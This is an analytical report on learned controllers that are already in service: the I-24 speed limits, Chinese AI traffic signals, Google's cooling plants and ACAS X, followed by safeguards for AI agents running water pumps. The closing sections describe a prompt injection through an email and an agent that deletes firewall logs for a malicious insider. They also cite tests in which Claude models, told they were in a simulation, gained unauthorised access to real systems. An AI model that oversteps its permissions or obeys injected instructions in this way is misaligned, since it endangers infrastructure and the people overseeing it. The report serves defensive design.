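CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, a notice on a research network's website, announced "98% effectiveness" after 70 million decisions. The 98% does not measure effectiveness. It is the share of decisions that the guards left alone, and it leaves out some of the gantries:

| Decisions that no guard changed | Westbound | Eastbound |
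|---|---|---|
| All gantries, all day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| All gantries, peak hours | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Without gantries that have a lower maximum, all day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Without gantries that have a lower maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

Six gantries in each direction have a legal maximum below 70 mph. The shared policy has no input for the legal maximum, so it keeps choosing 70 mph there in light traffic, and the software lowers it. Excluding these gantries is a fair way to judge how well the policy responds to traffic, because the software is only correcting for a fact the policy lacks. But excluding them misrepresents how often the policy's choices take effect on the road.

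The peak-hour rows matter more than the daily ones because at three in the morning the right limit is nearly always 70, and almost any controller would post it. When eastbound traffic is heavy, the guards change more than one decision in eight, mostly through speed matching. Over a whole day, they change about 3,200 decisions on the 55 gantries with the ordinary maximum, or nearly 60 per gantry.

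Even these figures do not show how often the policy would have chosen a forbidden limit. The mask removes forbidden limits before the policy chooses, so a decision counts as the policy's own even if the mask removed the limit it would otherwise have chosen. Government Technology's *Study Uses AI to Set Speed Limits on Tennessee Freeway* reported in 2024 that the AI still sometimes suggested limits that would break the law. The researchers expected this and built the mask because of it, but they have not published how often it happens.

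### Fewer crashes, but because of what?

According to the 2025 paper's abstract, the speed-limit system lowered the crash rate by 26% and reduced secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, by 50%. The researchers compared the year before 20 June 2023 with the year after. They split crashes by whether the nearest sign was "active", meaning that it showed a speed below its maximum. For the earlier year, before the signs existed, they ran old radar data through the algorithm to find out when a sign would have been active.

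| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| While active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| While inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% matches the sum of the first two changes, a 14% fall and a 12% rise. Adding them assumes that crashes during active periods would also have risen by 12% without the signs. Even on that assumption, the sum overstates the reduction. Crashes would have risen from 18.4 to 20.7 a month, and the actual figure of 15.8 is 24% lower.

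The assumption is plausible but unproven. Traffic grew by 6.6%, and over the same period total crashes rose by about 19% on nearby Interstate 65 and 9% on nearby Interstate 40. But crashes in free-flowing traffic and crashes at the end of a queue have different causes, so they need not grow together. The combined total of the two kinds hardly changed.

Chance could also explain part of the 14% drop. Crashes fell from about 221 in one year to 190 in the next, and if crashes occur independently, two years with the same underlying risk would differ by at least that much about one time in eight. The halving of secondary crashes is too large to explain this way.

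The greater problem for this report's question is that the data combine results from two controllers. Written rules ran the signs for most of the year after launch, and the learned policy ran them for only the last 104 days. The researchers disclose this and explain that they combined the periods to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects. Any effect the signs had on safety that year therefore came mostly under the written rules.

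Tennessee's report separates the phases and compares each with the same months in earlier years:

| Change from earlier years | First three months of the signs | Written rules, Sept 2023–Feb 2024 | Learned policy, March–Dec 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary crashes | −18% | −1% | −16% |
| Rear-end crashes | −17% | 0% | −23% |
| Estimated cost of crashes | −30% | −18% | +14% |
| Westbound travel time | +3% | +2% | +7% |

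Rear-end crashes fell 23%, from 662 to 510. This is the most favourable figure for the learned policy, since earlier warnings should prevent such crashes. But primary crashes fell slightly more in the first three months, before the decision support system was running. The seasons also differed, traffic was growing and drivers were still getting used to the signs, so the table cannot isolate the learned policy's effect.

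The report attributes the 14% rise in the cost row, about $32 million, to more serious injuries. But it counts only three more serious-injury crashes, at about $1.25 million each, and one fewer fatal crash, which it values at $13.2 million. Together, those two changes would have lowered the cost.

Crash counts on this road also depend on which database is used. In a five-month check, the traffic centre had logged 56% of the crashes that the cameras detected, the police database contained 45%, and 36% appeared in neither. If the signs now lead operators to notice and log more crashes, the traffic centre's records understate the improvement.

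An on-off study, like the one in Mesa, would have avoided many of these difficulties. Tennessee ruled it out because it did not want to deprive the public of the system's possible benefits. But the agency could have compared the two algorithms without switching off the signs, by alternating weeks of learned control with weeks of the old written rules, because those rules were still running in shadow in June 2024. The road has more than 50 rear-end crashes a month, so a year or two of alternation might have been enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the table.

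### Two evaluations and a wide gap

Tennessee's report estimates the project's benefits at 4.98 times its cost. The project cost $74.5 million in 2023 dollars, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Total Cost to Deploy ITS Improvements* (2026) repeats the breakdown: about $5.8 million for the decision support system, almost all of the rest for signs, sensors and other roadside equipment, and $1 million a year to run everything. An agency that already has the signs and sensors would pay much less than the total to add a learned policy.

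The benefits are less certain. The report estimates them at $30.4 million a year, nearly all from avoided crashes, and $13.2 million of that comes from avoiding a single fatal crash. Fatal crashes on the corridor fell from nine a year to eight while the comparison highways stayed level, so the report counts one fatal crash prevented every year for 15 years. Without that crash, the benefit-cost ratio falls from 4.98 to about 2.8. Stantec, the company that managed the project for the state, also carried out the evaluation.

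A second evaluation reached a much lower figure. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, a state-funded University of Tennessee study, used other Nashville highways to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without the signs. They estimate that rear-end crashes fell by 14% and sideswipe crashes by 3.2%. Secondary crashes fell by 18%, from 213 in the two years before the signs to 174 in the two years after. The other study, which identified such crashes differently, found that they halved. Gu and Han calculate a return of $1.13 per dollar over ten years, using a higher discount rate than the other study and excluding fatal crashes and savings in delay.

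Gu and Han left out delay savings because they found none. With the signs in use, congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer, and westbound peak-hour delay per mile rose by about 41%. Growing traffic explains some of this, and they suspect that the signs' cautious settings also contributed. They found that drivers in the fast lane often ignored the limits, especially on the morning trip into Nashville, and recommend more enforcement.

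Gu and Han's table reports an 18.1% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but it lists 34 with the signs in place against a prediction of about 29, which is a rise. The reduction would be right if the true count were 24, so the 34 may be a typing error. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) repeats the 18.1% as the fall in crashes overall, but adding up Gu and Han's categories gives roughly 6%.

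In the title of *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation credits the system with 14% fewer crashes on the corridor. That figure applies only to the hours when the signs were active, and the same summary puts the fall in all primary crashes at 7%. The 2026 federal summaries condense the two Tennessee reports and contain no new measurements, so an agency that finds the same number in several places has still found only one source.

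Neither evaluation tested the learned policy by itself. Gu and Han state that they did not evaluate the decision support system because they had limited access to it and it was deployed in late summer 2025. That date conflicts with the other accounts, which all date the learned policy's deployment to March 2024. The later date may refer to another part of the system, or the evaluators may not have known which algorithm was setting the speed limits they studied. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploy system-wide data integration and conduct a data quality assessment* (2026) repeats their complaint that contractors held much of the data, which made independent assessment harder. An agency can prevent this by writing evaluators' access into its contracts before the system goes live.

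### Does it still run?

The learned controller is probably still running on Interstate 24, though the most recent sources do not say so explicitly. In March 2025 Zhang and colleagues wrote that the system was operating continuously. Tennessee's final report, from July 2025, lists it as deployed for full-time use in the Nashville traffic centre and includes crash data up to the end of 2024. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's project page, *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor*, describes a team still managing the corridor but does not mention the learned policy. The federal summaries from 2026 do not state which algorithm now runs the signs.

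By the end of 2024 the system had moved from pilot to routine operation, with no planned end date. Tennessee is looking for places to install the same software in its other large cities and has designed the system to work on roads without overhead gantries. The researchers have also published the deployed algorithm and a sample of its traffic data, so another agency can rerun the algorithm's decisions from a real morning peak and check each guard before installing any signs.

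## Which other learned controllers are in service, and on what terms?

Shanghai's traffic police run the largest candidate, a system that is built on a trained model and covered more than 1,800 intersections by December 2026. Google has let trained models set the controls of its data-centre cooling plants since 2018. Several other systems that people call AI either use decision methods that engineers wrote or only give advice. In nearly every case, whoever built or runs the system also measured its results.

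### Shanghai: a model trained on officers' knowledge

Traffic police run the signals in Chinese cities. The Shanghai government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025) reports that the police traffic department developed the system inside its own road management platform. The trial began in March 2025.

杨 (2026), a reporter for the Xinmin Evening News, describes how the police trained the model. They first gave it general knowledge about traffic, which they compared to a university education. At that stage, when cars stopped briefly for pedestrians, the model mistook this for a traffic jam. Officers therefore compiled more than 6,000 typical cases of vehicles stuck in an intersection, and after five rounds of training the accuracy of its alerts rose from 84.4% to 96.7%. They also assembled over 950,000 items about roads, signals, signs, causes of congestion and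 remedies, and tuned the model 48 times with experienced officers as teachers. After that it could draft signal plans.

The system learns from examples and expert correction. None of the accounts mentions a simulator, a numerical reward or trial and error, so it probably doesn't use reinforcement learning. It seems closer to a language model trained to do a signal engineer's desk work.

The police now receive a congestion alert within 5 to 10 seconds instead of 5 to 10 minutes, and a new signal plan goes out immediately instead of after one or two weeks. According to Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026), the early version only adjusted signals automatically. The later version, which the police call an agent, also proposes lane changes and new groupings of signals.

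*上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源* (周, 2026) describes one case in detail, the Wujiaochang shopping district, which the system began diagnosing in May 2026. The system traced much of the congestion to one intersection, where the cycle lane was too narrow and drivers turning left met a red light at the next signal, a short distance away, so their queue backed up into the intersection. It recommended widening the cycle lane and stopping right-turning cars when the queue of bicycles was long. The traffic department then drew up the signal plan, which clears the queue at the next signal 12 seconds before releasing the traffic behind it.

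Both remedies are conventional once in place. A red light that responds to a queue of bicycles is actuated control, and the 12 seconds are an offset. The trained model did the engineer's work of finding the cause and suggesting the rule. Alerts about conflicts between cars and bicycles fell from over 300 per evening peak to between 20 and 30. Much of that drop must come from the wider lane, however, and the alerts come from the police's own system.

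It is less clear how much the model changes signal timing without a person involved. Descriptions of automatic adjustments and immediate dispatch suggest that ordinary timing changes can go straight to the lights, but at Wujiaochang an officer decided whether to act on the advice. None of the accounts explains which limits a plan must satisfy before it takes effect, or who stops a bad one.

### Three sets of results that don't fit together

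Shanghai has published average speed gains three times:

| Date | Intersections covered | Gain at intersections | Gain on key roads | Gain in core areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 360 | 12.9% | | |
| July 2026 | Over 1,200 | 4.1% | 14.3% (15 roads) | 12% (5 areas) |
| December 2026 | Over 1,800 | 11.9% | 13.4% (21 roads) | 10.6% (6 areas) |

The figures for roads and areas fall a little as the system spreads, as you would expect if the police started with the most promising places. The figures for intersections cannot be one running average. If the first 360 intersections had kept their 12.9% gain, the next 840 would have gained almost nothing. If those 1,200 had then kept their 4.1%, the next 600 would have needed a gain of about 27% to bring the average to 11.9%. The police probably changed the method, the comparison period or the set of intersections between announcements.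 Traffic in July, when schools close, also differs from traffic in December.

The January figure of 12.9% doesn't quite match the average speeds 杨 reports, which rose from 21.87 to 24.53 km/h, or 12.2%. The 12.9% could be an average of the percentage changes at each intersection, which need not equal the percentage change in average speed.

A 12.2% higher speed means about 11% less time on the same stretch of road, and a 4.1% higher speed means about 4% less. Both reductions are within the range that adaptive systems have achieved on American roads, so the numbers are believable. But at least three other things changed as well, so these numbers can't be used to determine how much of the gain the model produced.

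Under a contract worth 4.1 million yuan, 上海市公安局's *SCATS 信号系统技术服务、运行及调试（逐步试点）的合同*, the police paid a contractor to keep adjusting cycles, splits and offsets at SCATS intersections in five areas throughout 2025. One of those areas, Yangpu, contains the best-known sites of the AI trial. If the contractor retimed any of those intersections during the trial, improvements from that ordinary retiming would appear as a benefit of the model.

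New sensors may also explain some of the improvement, since better detection would have helped SCATS too. The system had more than 7,200 roadside devices by December 2026, about four per intersection, and one district's police (上海市公安局普陀分局, 2026) budgeted 27.8 million yuan (about $4 million) for the supporting equipment.

The third is changes to the road itself. The most quoted success is an intersection beside Changhai hospital, where speeds rose by about half while 19% more traffic passed through. The model showed that cars queuing for the hospital's full car park were blocking some lanes while others had green lights and no traffic. The fix was a reversible lane, so this result provides little evidence about learned signal timing.

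The speeds come from a navigation company rather than the police, which makes them more credible, but no account names an outside evaluator who chose the sites and periods to compare. The police also buy navigation data to help design signal strategies (上海市公安局, *全量 OD 数据购买服务项目*, 2026), so the same kind of data may now be used both to guide the system and to evaluate it. Interstate 24's learned policy looked better when researchers evaluated it with its own radar than with cameras.

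### Haidian and Chaoyang: what picks the plan?

Beijing's districts have bought systems from technology companies. In Haidian, the northwestern technology district, 19 intersections were using one by June 2026, according to Beijing Daily (北京日报) in *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). Cameras and other sensors feed a moving 3D copy of the traffic. A large model analyses flows, queues and congestion, and the system generates about 200 signal plans within 50 seconds. It may add 1 to 15 seconds to a green light at a congested intersection.

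Fifteen seconds is a large step compared with SCOOT's four. At the example crossing, with its 80-second cycle, adding 15 seconds for the north-south road in every cycle would lengthen the cycle to 95 seconds if nothing else changed. About 14.25 vehicles would then arrive on the quieter east-west road per cycle but only 14 could leave, so the queue there would grow by one vehicle every four cycles, even though every green stayed within its limits. Haidian's software may well take the time from another phase or give it back later, but the articles about it don't cover this.

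They also leave open which part of the system chooses among the 200 plans. 京报网's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) calls the first 13 intersections Beijing's first use of a large AI model for signal control. Gong (2026), in *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter*, names the company, ZKBRAIN, and attributes the control to its "proprietary algorithms". That could mean a trained policy or, equally, a trained model that measures the traffic and a conventional search that scores candidate plans. A search would more naturally explain why the system generates 200 of them.

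In Chaoyang, the large district east of the centre, 62 intersections have used a system from the company China TransInfo since June 2026. The contractor, quoted in 北京日报's *AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026), lists five software agents, for coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. The diagnosis agent recognises more than 30 kinds of traffic event, the optimisation agent writes a new plan, and the control agent sends it to the street. A full round of inspection takes 15 to 20 minutes, which is slow for adaptive control. The agents may therefore be computing fresh plans from current counts, as some systems did before SCOOT, though with much better data.

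Both districts report bigger gains than well-designed tests of adaptive control usually find. At 13 intersections in Haidian, average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%. In Chaoyang, delay at the main intersections fell by at least 15% on average, and stops along coordinated roads fell by 25.2%. An off-peak return trip on Chaoyang Road passes 58 signals, and a driver now stops seven or eight times instead of 18 or 19.

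The baseline probably explains much of this. The Haidian article describes the old signals as running one fixed plan around the clock, and the Chaoyang article describes green lights with no cars and drivers waiting at red with no cross traffic. Ordinary actuated control removes much of that waste. Neither article identifies who measured the results. In Chaoyang, one of the system's own five agents handles evaluation.

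The Beijing News (新京报) commentary *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026) praises the Chaoyang system but warns that it depends heavily on sensors and networks, and calls for a manual takeover plan so that signals can return to conventional control after a fault. The district may already have such a plan, but neither the commentary nor the article about the system mentions one.

### Pittsburgh's Surtrac, and a street in Wisconsin

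Surtrac, a traffic control system from Carnegie Mellon University, has run on streets in Pittsburgh since June 2012. It uses automated scheduling, an older form of artificial intelligence, and its control method has no trained components, though many articles call it AI traffic control.

The software at each intersection groups approaching vehicles into clusters and treats each cluster as a job that needs the intersection for a certain time. Suppose four cars are waiting on the east-west road, which has the green light, and 12 cars will arrive from the south in ten seconds. Clearing the four takes 8 seconds and changing the lights takes another 5, so the 12 cars each wait 3 seconds, or 36 vehicle-seconds in total. If the lights change at once, the 12 cars pass without stopping, but the four wait until second 39, or 156 vehicle-seconds in total. The software compares such sequences, starts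 the best one, and replans second by second as new data arrive. It also sends each downstream intersection information about which vehicles to expect.

Surtrac's nine-intersection pilot cut travel times by more than 25% and waiting by about 40% on average, by its developers' measurements. The system spread to about 50 intersections in the city. Its developers founded a company in 2015 that took it to other places, and Miovision, a Canadian maker of traffic equipment, later bought the company and its product. Surtrac operates on the same terms as any other adaptive system.

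Newer American products are harder to classify. In a September 2026 press release, the City of West Allis, Wisconsin, announced that a system from NoTraffic was adjusting 12 signals on a street that takes traffic diverted from a motorway rebuilding project. The system detects vehicles with video and radar and continuously retimes the lights. The release calls this AI-based optimisation but does not explain whether a trained model sets the signal timings or only recognises the vehicles.

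Average delay fell from 23.6 to 17.6 seconds per vehicle, and drivers ran 7.4% fewer red lights. West Allis measured this itself, with a platform that also supplies the before-and-after data. The city estimates five-year benefits of $25.5 million, or 71 times the cost. But that is only 33 times the roughly $770,000 the state contributed, so the city's ratio must leave out more than half of that money. The system cost about $64,000 per intersection, close to what agencies reported in the 2010 survey of adaptive control.

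### Green Light: Google advises, engineers decide

Google's Green Light needs no roadside equipment. Google uses the movements of phones running Google Maps to estimate how an intersection's signals work and where drivers stop unnecessarily. Green Light then recommends a change, such as a different offset between two neighbouring signals at certain hours, and shows the expected effect. City engineers accept or reject the change, and can enter an accepted one in their existing system in a few minutes.

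By October 2023 the service covered 70 intersections in 12 cities, including Seattle, Manchester, Hamburg and Jakarta, and Boston joined in 2024. Google reported up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at the intersections. Both figures are best cases, and Google calculated them from the same kind of data that produced the recommendations.

These terms make it easy for a city to join, because the engineer who approves a change has the same responsibility as for any other retiming, and no new software interacts with the signals. A person has to review every change, which slows the process, so Green Light can correct outdated timing plans but doesn't respond to the same day's traffic. Where poor baselines inflated the apparent benefit of adaptive control, a service like this might have achieved much of the gain.

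### Google's cooling plants go from advice to control

Google has let a learned system control equipment directly in its data centres, a step it avoids with Green Light. A cooling plant has pumps, chillers and towers with many settings that affect one another, and the best combination varies with the weather and the server load. Engineers at Google and its research company DeepMind trained neural networks on years of the plant's sensor records to predict energy use, and further networks to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour.

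In 2016, cooling energy at one site fell by up to 40% when operators followed the system's recommendations. Operators found the advice useful but said carrying it out took too much effort and supervision. In 2018, Google announced that the system now controlled cooling plants directly.

Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors. The networks predict the effects of different combinations of settings, and from those that satisfy the safety limits, the software picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Only the predictions are learned, so engineers can read the objective and the constraints, which they cannot do with a policy that turns observations straight into actions.

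The software discards settings when its networks are unsure of their prediction. The plant's local control system then checks each instruction against the operators' limits. The operators chose narrower limits than the equipment would allow, giving up some savings. If the connection breaks or a limit is crossed, the plant returns to its ordinary rules, and operators can leave AI control at any time. Tennessee later used the same arrangement of mask, guard and fallback on Interstate 24.

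The savings started at about 12% and reached around 30% after nine months, as the models trained on more data. Google compared its plants with their own past performance and published no outside audit. In 2022 DeepMind and the building equipment company Trane reported that reinforcement learning saved 9% and 13% at two commercial buildings, compared with the existing rule-based controls. As with traffic signals, a better baseline may explain part of the drop from 30% to about 10%, although the buildings also differed from data centres.

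### ACAS X: tables that outsiders could check

ACAS X warns airline pilots of an imminent collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. It succeeds TCAS, which follows rules that engineers wrote and revised by hand over decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began funding the new approach at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory around 2008.

The laboratory modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process, as researchers do for learned traffic signals. The state consists of the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time left until they pass and the advice already in force. A computer calculates the value of every piece of advice in every state, starting when the aircraft pass and working backwards one second at a time. It can do this exactly, without trial and error, because the problem has few variables and a natural end.

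Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. If the chance of a near collision is 2% without an alert and 0.1% with an alert to climb, the expected penalties are 0.02 and 0.011, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the chance without an alert is only 0.5%, the expected penalty is 0.005 and the system stays quiet. People chose the penalties and the model of how aircraft move, but nobody wrote the resulting advice, and in that respect the tables resemble a learned policy.

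The aircraft carries the finished tables, and the equipment looks up the answer about once a second. The developers tested the tables on large numbers of simulated encounters built from radar recordings, showed the results to pilots and controllers, adjusted the penalties and computed the tables again. In the simulations, the tables gave a lower risk of collision than TCAS, with fewer unnecessary alerts. Flight tests began in 2013.

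Because the tables are finite and fixed, outsiders could check them before anyone relied on them. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon universities proved, for a simplified model of flight, which advice is safe in each situation. In 2015 they compared the results with a development version of the tables, found states where the advice did not keep the aircraft apart, and reported them to the developers. The check covered the whole table, which a year of operation without incident could not do.

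RTCA, an industry and government committee, published the standard for airliners in 2018. The standard specifies the tables and the rest of the logic, so every manufacturer's equipment behaves the same way. The FAA uses the standard to approve equipment. The process took about ten years.

The tables in the version for drones take up about two gigabytes, so researchers at Stanford University trained 45 small neural networks to imitate them in a few megabytes, but the certified standard kept the tables. Proving even a handful of safety properties for those networks, with 300 nodes each, required a new verification method and in some cases many hours of computing, and one property turned out to be false.

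### The terms side by side

| System | What training produced | What it may change | How often | Who can overrule it | Who measured the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai signals | A model of congestion and its remedies | Signal plans; proposes road changes | Alerts in 5–10 s, plans at once | Traffic police, by an unpublished procedure | Traffic police, with navigation data |
| Haidian signals | Traffic analysis, perhaps the choice of plan | Greens, by 1–15 s | About 200 plans in 50 s | Unclear | Unclear |
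| Chaoyang signals | Unclear | Signal plans | Every 15–20 min | Unclear | Unclear |
| Surtrac | Nothing in the control method | When each phase starts and ends | Second by second | City engineers | Its developers |
| Green Light | Estimates of traffic and signal timing | Nothing directly | When an engineer agrees | City engineers, in advance | Google |
| Google cooling | Predictions of energy use and temperature | Plant settings within operators' limits | Every 5 min | Operators, at any time | Google |
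| ACAS X | Nothing, but a computer calculated the tables | Advice to the pilot | About once a second | The pilot, if the advice seems dangerous | Developers, regulators and outside researchers |

The interval between decisions seems to determine how a controller is checked. A cooling plant changes slowly, so an operator has time to notice a bad setting and leave AI control, and Google could put much of its effort into monitoring. A pilot has perhaps 25 seconds, too little time to review the advice, so nearly all the scrutiny of ACAS X came before it flew. Traffic signals fall in between, since one bad green is over in a minute and does little harm, but no operator can watch 1,800 intersections, so the city has to rely on the fixed limits instead.

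### Why did some owners move faster?

Google took about two years to go from advice to direct control. Shanghai went from a first trial to 360 intersections in under ten months and to more than 1,800 within 21 months, slightly missing the target of 1,800 by the end of October set in the Shanghai government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). Tennessee gave its learned policy control after ten weeks of shadow testing, though more than three years after winning the grant. ACAS X took a decade to get a standard.

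The terms could depend on the size of the possible loss, which fits the cases better than who bears it. In both Shanghai and Tennessee, the worst a bad decision can normally do is waste time or withhold a warning. Who bears the loss fits only the two extremes: Google pays for an overheated server and keeps the money it saves, whereas passengers are the ones harmed by a mistake in ACAS X. It doesn't fit the cases in between, because drivers bear the effects of bad signal timings in both Shanghai and American cities, yet Shanghai moved faster than any American city.

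A slow process should make adoption easier, and cooling is the slowest of these. But speed can't explain the difference between cities, because traffic signals change as quickly in Shanghai as in Pittsburgh or Champaign.

Nearly all of these cases have a safe fallback, such as the cooling plant's written rules or the stored plans in a traffic signal cabinet. Thousands of American signal cabinets also have one, yet have never run a learned controller. An owner probably needs a fallback before agreeing to a learned controller, but a fallback alone isn't enough to persuade one.

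The remaining explanation, a single owner, fits best. Google owns its plants and wrote the software. Shanghai's police run the signals, developed the system and can make the districts pay for it. *2026 年徐汇区“治堵大模型”配套感知设备建设项目* (2026), a tender from the Xuhui district police (上海市公安局徐汇分局), describes the purchase of sensors as carrying out a city-level decision. ACAS X, by contrast, needed agreement among airlines, manufacturers and regulators in many countries, because the systems on two aircraft that meet must give compatible advice.

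American cities also own their signals, though, so ownership alone doesn't explain the difference. The difference may be that Shanghai can spread the cost of developing one system, and of the staff who understand it, over 1,800 intersections, more than four times as many as the average American adopter of adaptive control ran in 2015. Size can't be the full explanation either, since Los Angeles runs thousands of signals with an adaptive system that its own engineers wrote. The ranking of the four explanations is a judgement, because there are so few cases and failed projects are much less likely to be published.

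Systems with a single owner tend to get less outside examination, as the last column of the table shows. The owners who moved fastest measured their own results, while ACAS X, which had the most parties to satisfy, received by far the most outside examination. Tennessee, with its second evaluation, falls in between. Shanghai could make up much of the difference without slowing down. It already has the sensors and the navigation data, so it could run an on-off study at randomly selected intersections and let a university publish the speeds.

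## What carries over to AI agents in critical systems?

Most of the safeguards around Tennessee's learned speed limits would also work for an AI agent that runs water pumps, provided the agent can control the pumps only through a narrow interface with fixed limits. Evidence from testing carries over less well, because an agent may act differently in two identical situations, its developer may replace the model behind it within months, and it may detect that it is being tested.

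### Official advice to operators

Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, from signal cabinets to pumps. The main advice on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. Its definition of physical safety covers both wastewater treatment and automated traffic control.

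Under the agencies' four principles, operators should understand the particular risks of AI, check that they have a real need for it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. Much of the detail matches practice in traffic. Operators should consider established tools first, test on separate equipment and then with real hardware in the loop before going live, and decide in advance how poor performance must be before the plant returns to its ordinary controls.

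The agencies are stricter about large language models, the kind of model behind most AI agents. They say these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, partly because they can produce plausible but false information. The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They describe a typical arrangement in which predictive models run close to the machinery, and language models are used in the business offices on data exported from the plant.

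On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partners released guidance specific to AI agents. The Australian edition, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", although the agencies note that agents already increasingly operate in critical infrastructure. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggested live monitoring and a way to halt an agent.

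The US standards institute, NIST, is preparing advice specific to critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists what such systems need, including explainability, fail-safe operation and deterministic behaviour, meaning the same input always produces the same output. A frozen signal policy can be deterministic, but developers usually build some randomness into language models. NIST also has a centre for AI in critical infrastructure, and in November it published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents for comment (NIST, 2026).

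None of these documents imposes a requirement, whereas American signal engineers have binding rules on yellow lights and conflict monitors. A utility that wants an agent to run its pumps has to work out most of the rules itself.

### A town with three pumps

Suppose a town uses an average of 500 cubic metres of water an hour, rising to 1,000 between 6 and 8 pm. Three pumps, each moving 300 cubic metres an hour, lift the water to a 5,000-cubic-metre tank on a hill, and gravity carries it to the houses. The pumps can supply only 900 cubic metres an hour, so the tank makes up the difference during the evening peak. These figures are invented, but scheduling pumps is an ordinary problem for a water utility. This utility wants an AI agent to decide when the pumps run.

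The learned controllers that have reached public roads have little authority. The policy on Interstate 24 can only pick one of five speed limits. The utility can likewise limit the agent to choosing, every half hour, how many pumps to run, from zero to three. The agent's model may also be able to write software and send email, but those abilities don't affect the pumps if the equipment accepts only a number in that range.

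Action masking then works as it does for signals. The utility wants at least 2,000 cubic metres in the tank at all times, as a reserve for fires and breakdowns. At 5:30 pm the tank holds 2,300, and the town will use 300 by 6 pm.

| Pumps running, 5:30 to 6 pm | Tank at 6 pm | Tank at 8 pm, if all three pumps run from 6 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 m³ | 1,800 m³ |
| 1 | 2,150 m³ | 1,950 m³ |
| 2 | 2,300 m³ | 2,100 m³ |
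| 3 | 2,450 m³ | 2,250 m³ |

A mask that looked only half an hour ahead would allow all four choices. But if the agent chose to run no pumps or only one, the tank would fall below its reserve during the evening peak even if every pump ran then. The mask therefore has to look ahead to 8 pm and remove those two options. An engineer can check this rule by hand, and it holds whatever model the agent is built on.

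The utility also needs an equivalent of the conflict monitor. A float switch wired directly to the motors could start the pumps when the tank is low and stop them when it is nearly full. The agent must not be able to change the switch or anything the limits depend on. If it can recalibrate the tank's level sensor, the mask will apply the correct limits to a wrong water level.

A water network is harder to protect than a signal cabinet. A technician can test a conflict monitor against every possible conflict, but nobody can list all the dangerous states of a pipe network. The float switch also won't react to some of them. When pressure drops in a distant street, for example, dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks even though the tank is full. The utility needs pressure sensors at the weakest points and fixed rules for responding to their readings.

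The water network also has no equivalent of a traffic signal's flashing red. If the pumps stop when the tank is at its reserve level, the town has enough water for four hours at average demand or two at peak demand. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop by default in uncertain situations and refer them to a person. For the pumps, this must mean that the agent stops making decisions while a timer or the float switch runs the pumps.

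### More actions than anyone can list

An agent that can only send a number from zero to three is hardly worth buying. Staff would want it to read the maintenance records, notice that pump 2 is using more electricity than last month, book a contractor and plan around a burst main. Each of these permissions gives it another way to affect the pumps. Even if it cannot stop pump 3, it could record the pump as faulty, and a technician may then switch it off.

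A signal policy at our example crossing has eight permitted pairs of phases, and a mask can check each one. An agent with 20 software commands can combine them into about ten trillion different ten-step sequences, not counting the different inputs it can give each command. Nobody can list the harmful ones, and many harmful steps are legitimate in other situations. The agencies' guidance describes an agent that installs security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

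Agents can also go wrong in a way that signal policies cannot, because they take instructions in ordinary language. A false detector reading can make a signal policy choose a worse phase, but the phase will still be one of the eight. In an attack known as prompt injection, instructions hidden in a contractor's email could make an agent do anything its permissions allow.

The practical approach is therefore to limit what an agent's account can change. The agencies recommend giving each agent as few privileges as possible, using separate agents for separate roles, setting constraints that agents cannot override, and denying them write access to logs. In the town, one agent could read everything but write only proposals. A separate small program, the only one connected to the pumps, would accept a number from zero to three and apply the mask. A malicious email could still corrupt the number,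 but this would normally mean a higher electricity bill or extra wear on the motors.

The agent can still affect the system through people. No mask checks its reports, and a report about pump 3 could be false, so the technician has to inspect the pump before switching it off. Staff also have to check the agent's claims before doing anything else it tells them to do.

### Shadow tests and alternating weeks

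Engineers can learn more from a shadow test of pumps than from one of traffic signals, because signals change the traffic, whereas a town uses nearly the same amount of water whichever pumps are running. They can therefore use the agent's choices and the measured demand to calculate what the tank level and electricity bill would have been under the agent's control.

A shadow test needs real isolation. CISA and its partners prefer designs that provide it, in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no lasting access back in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which testers told the company's Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems.

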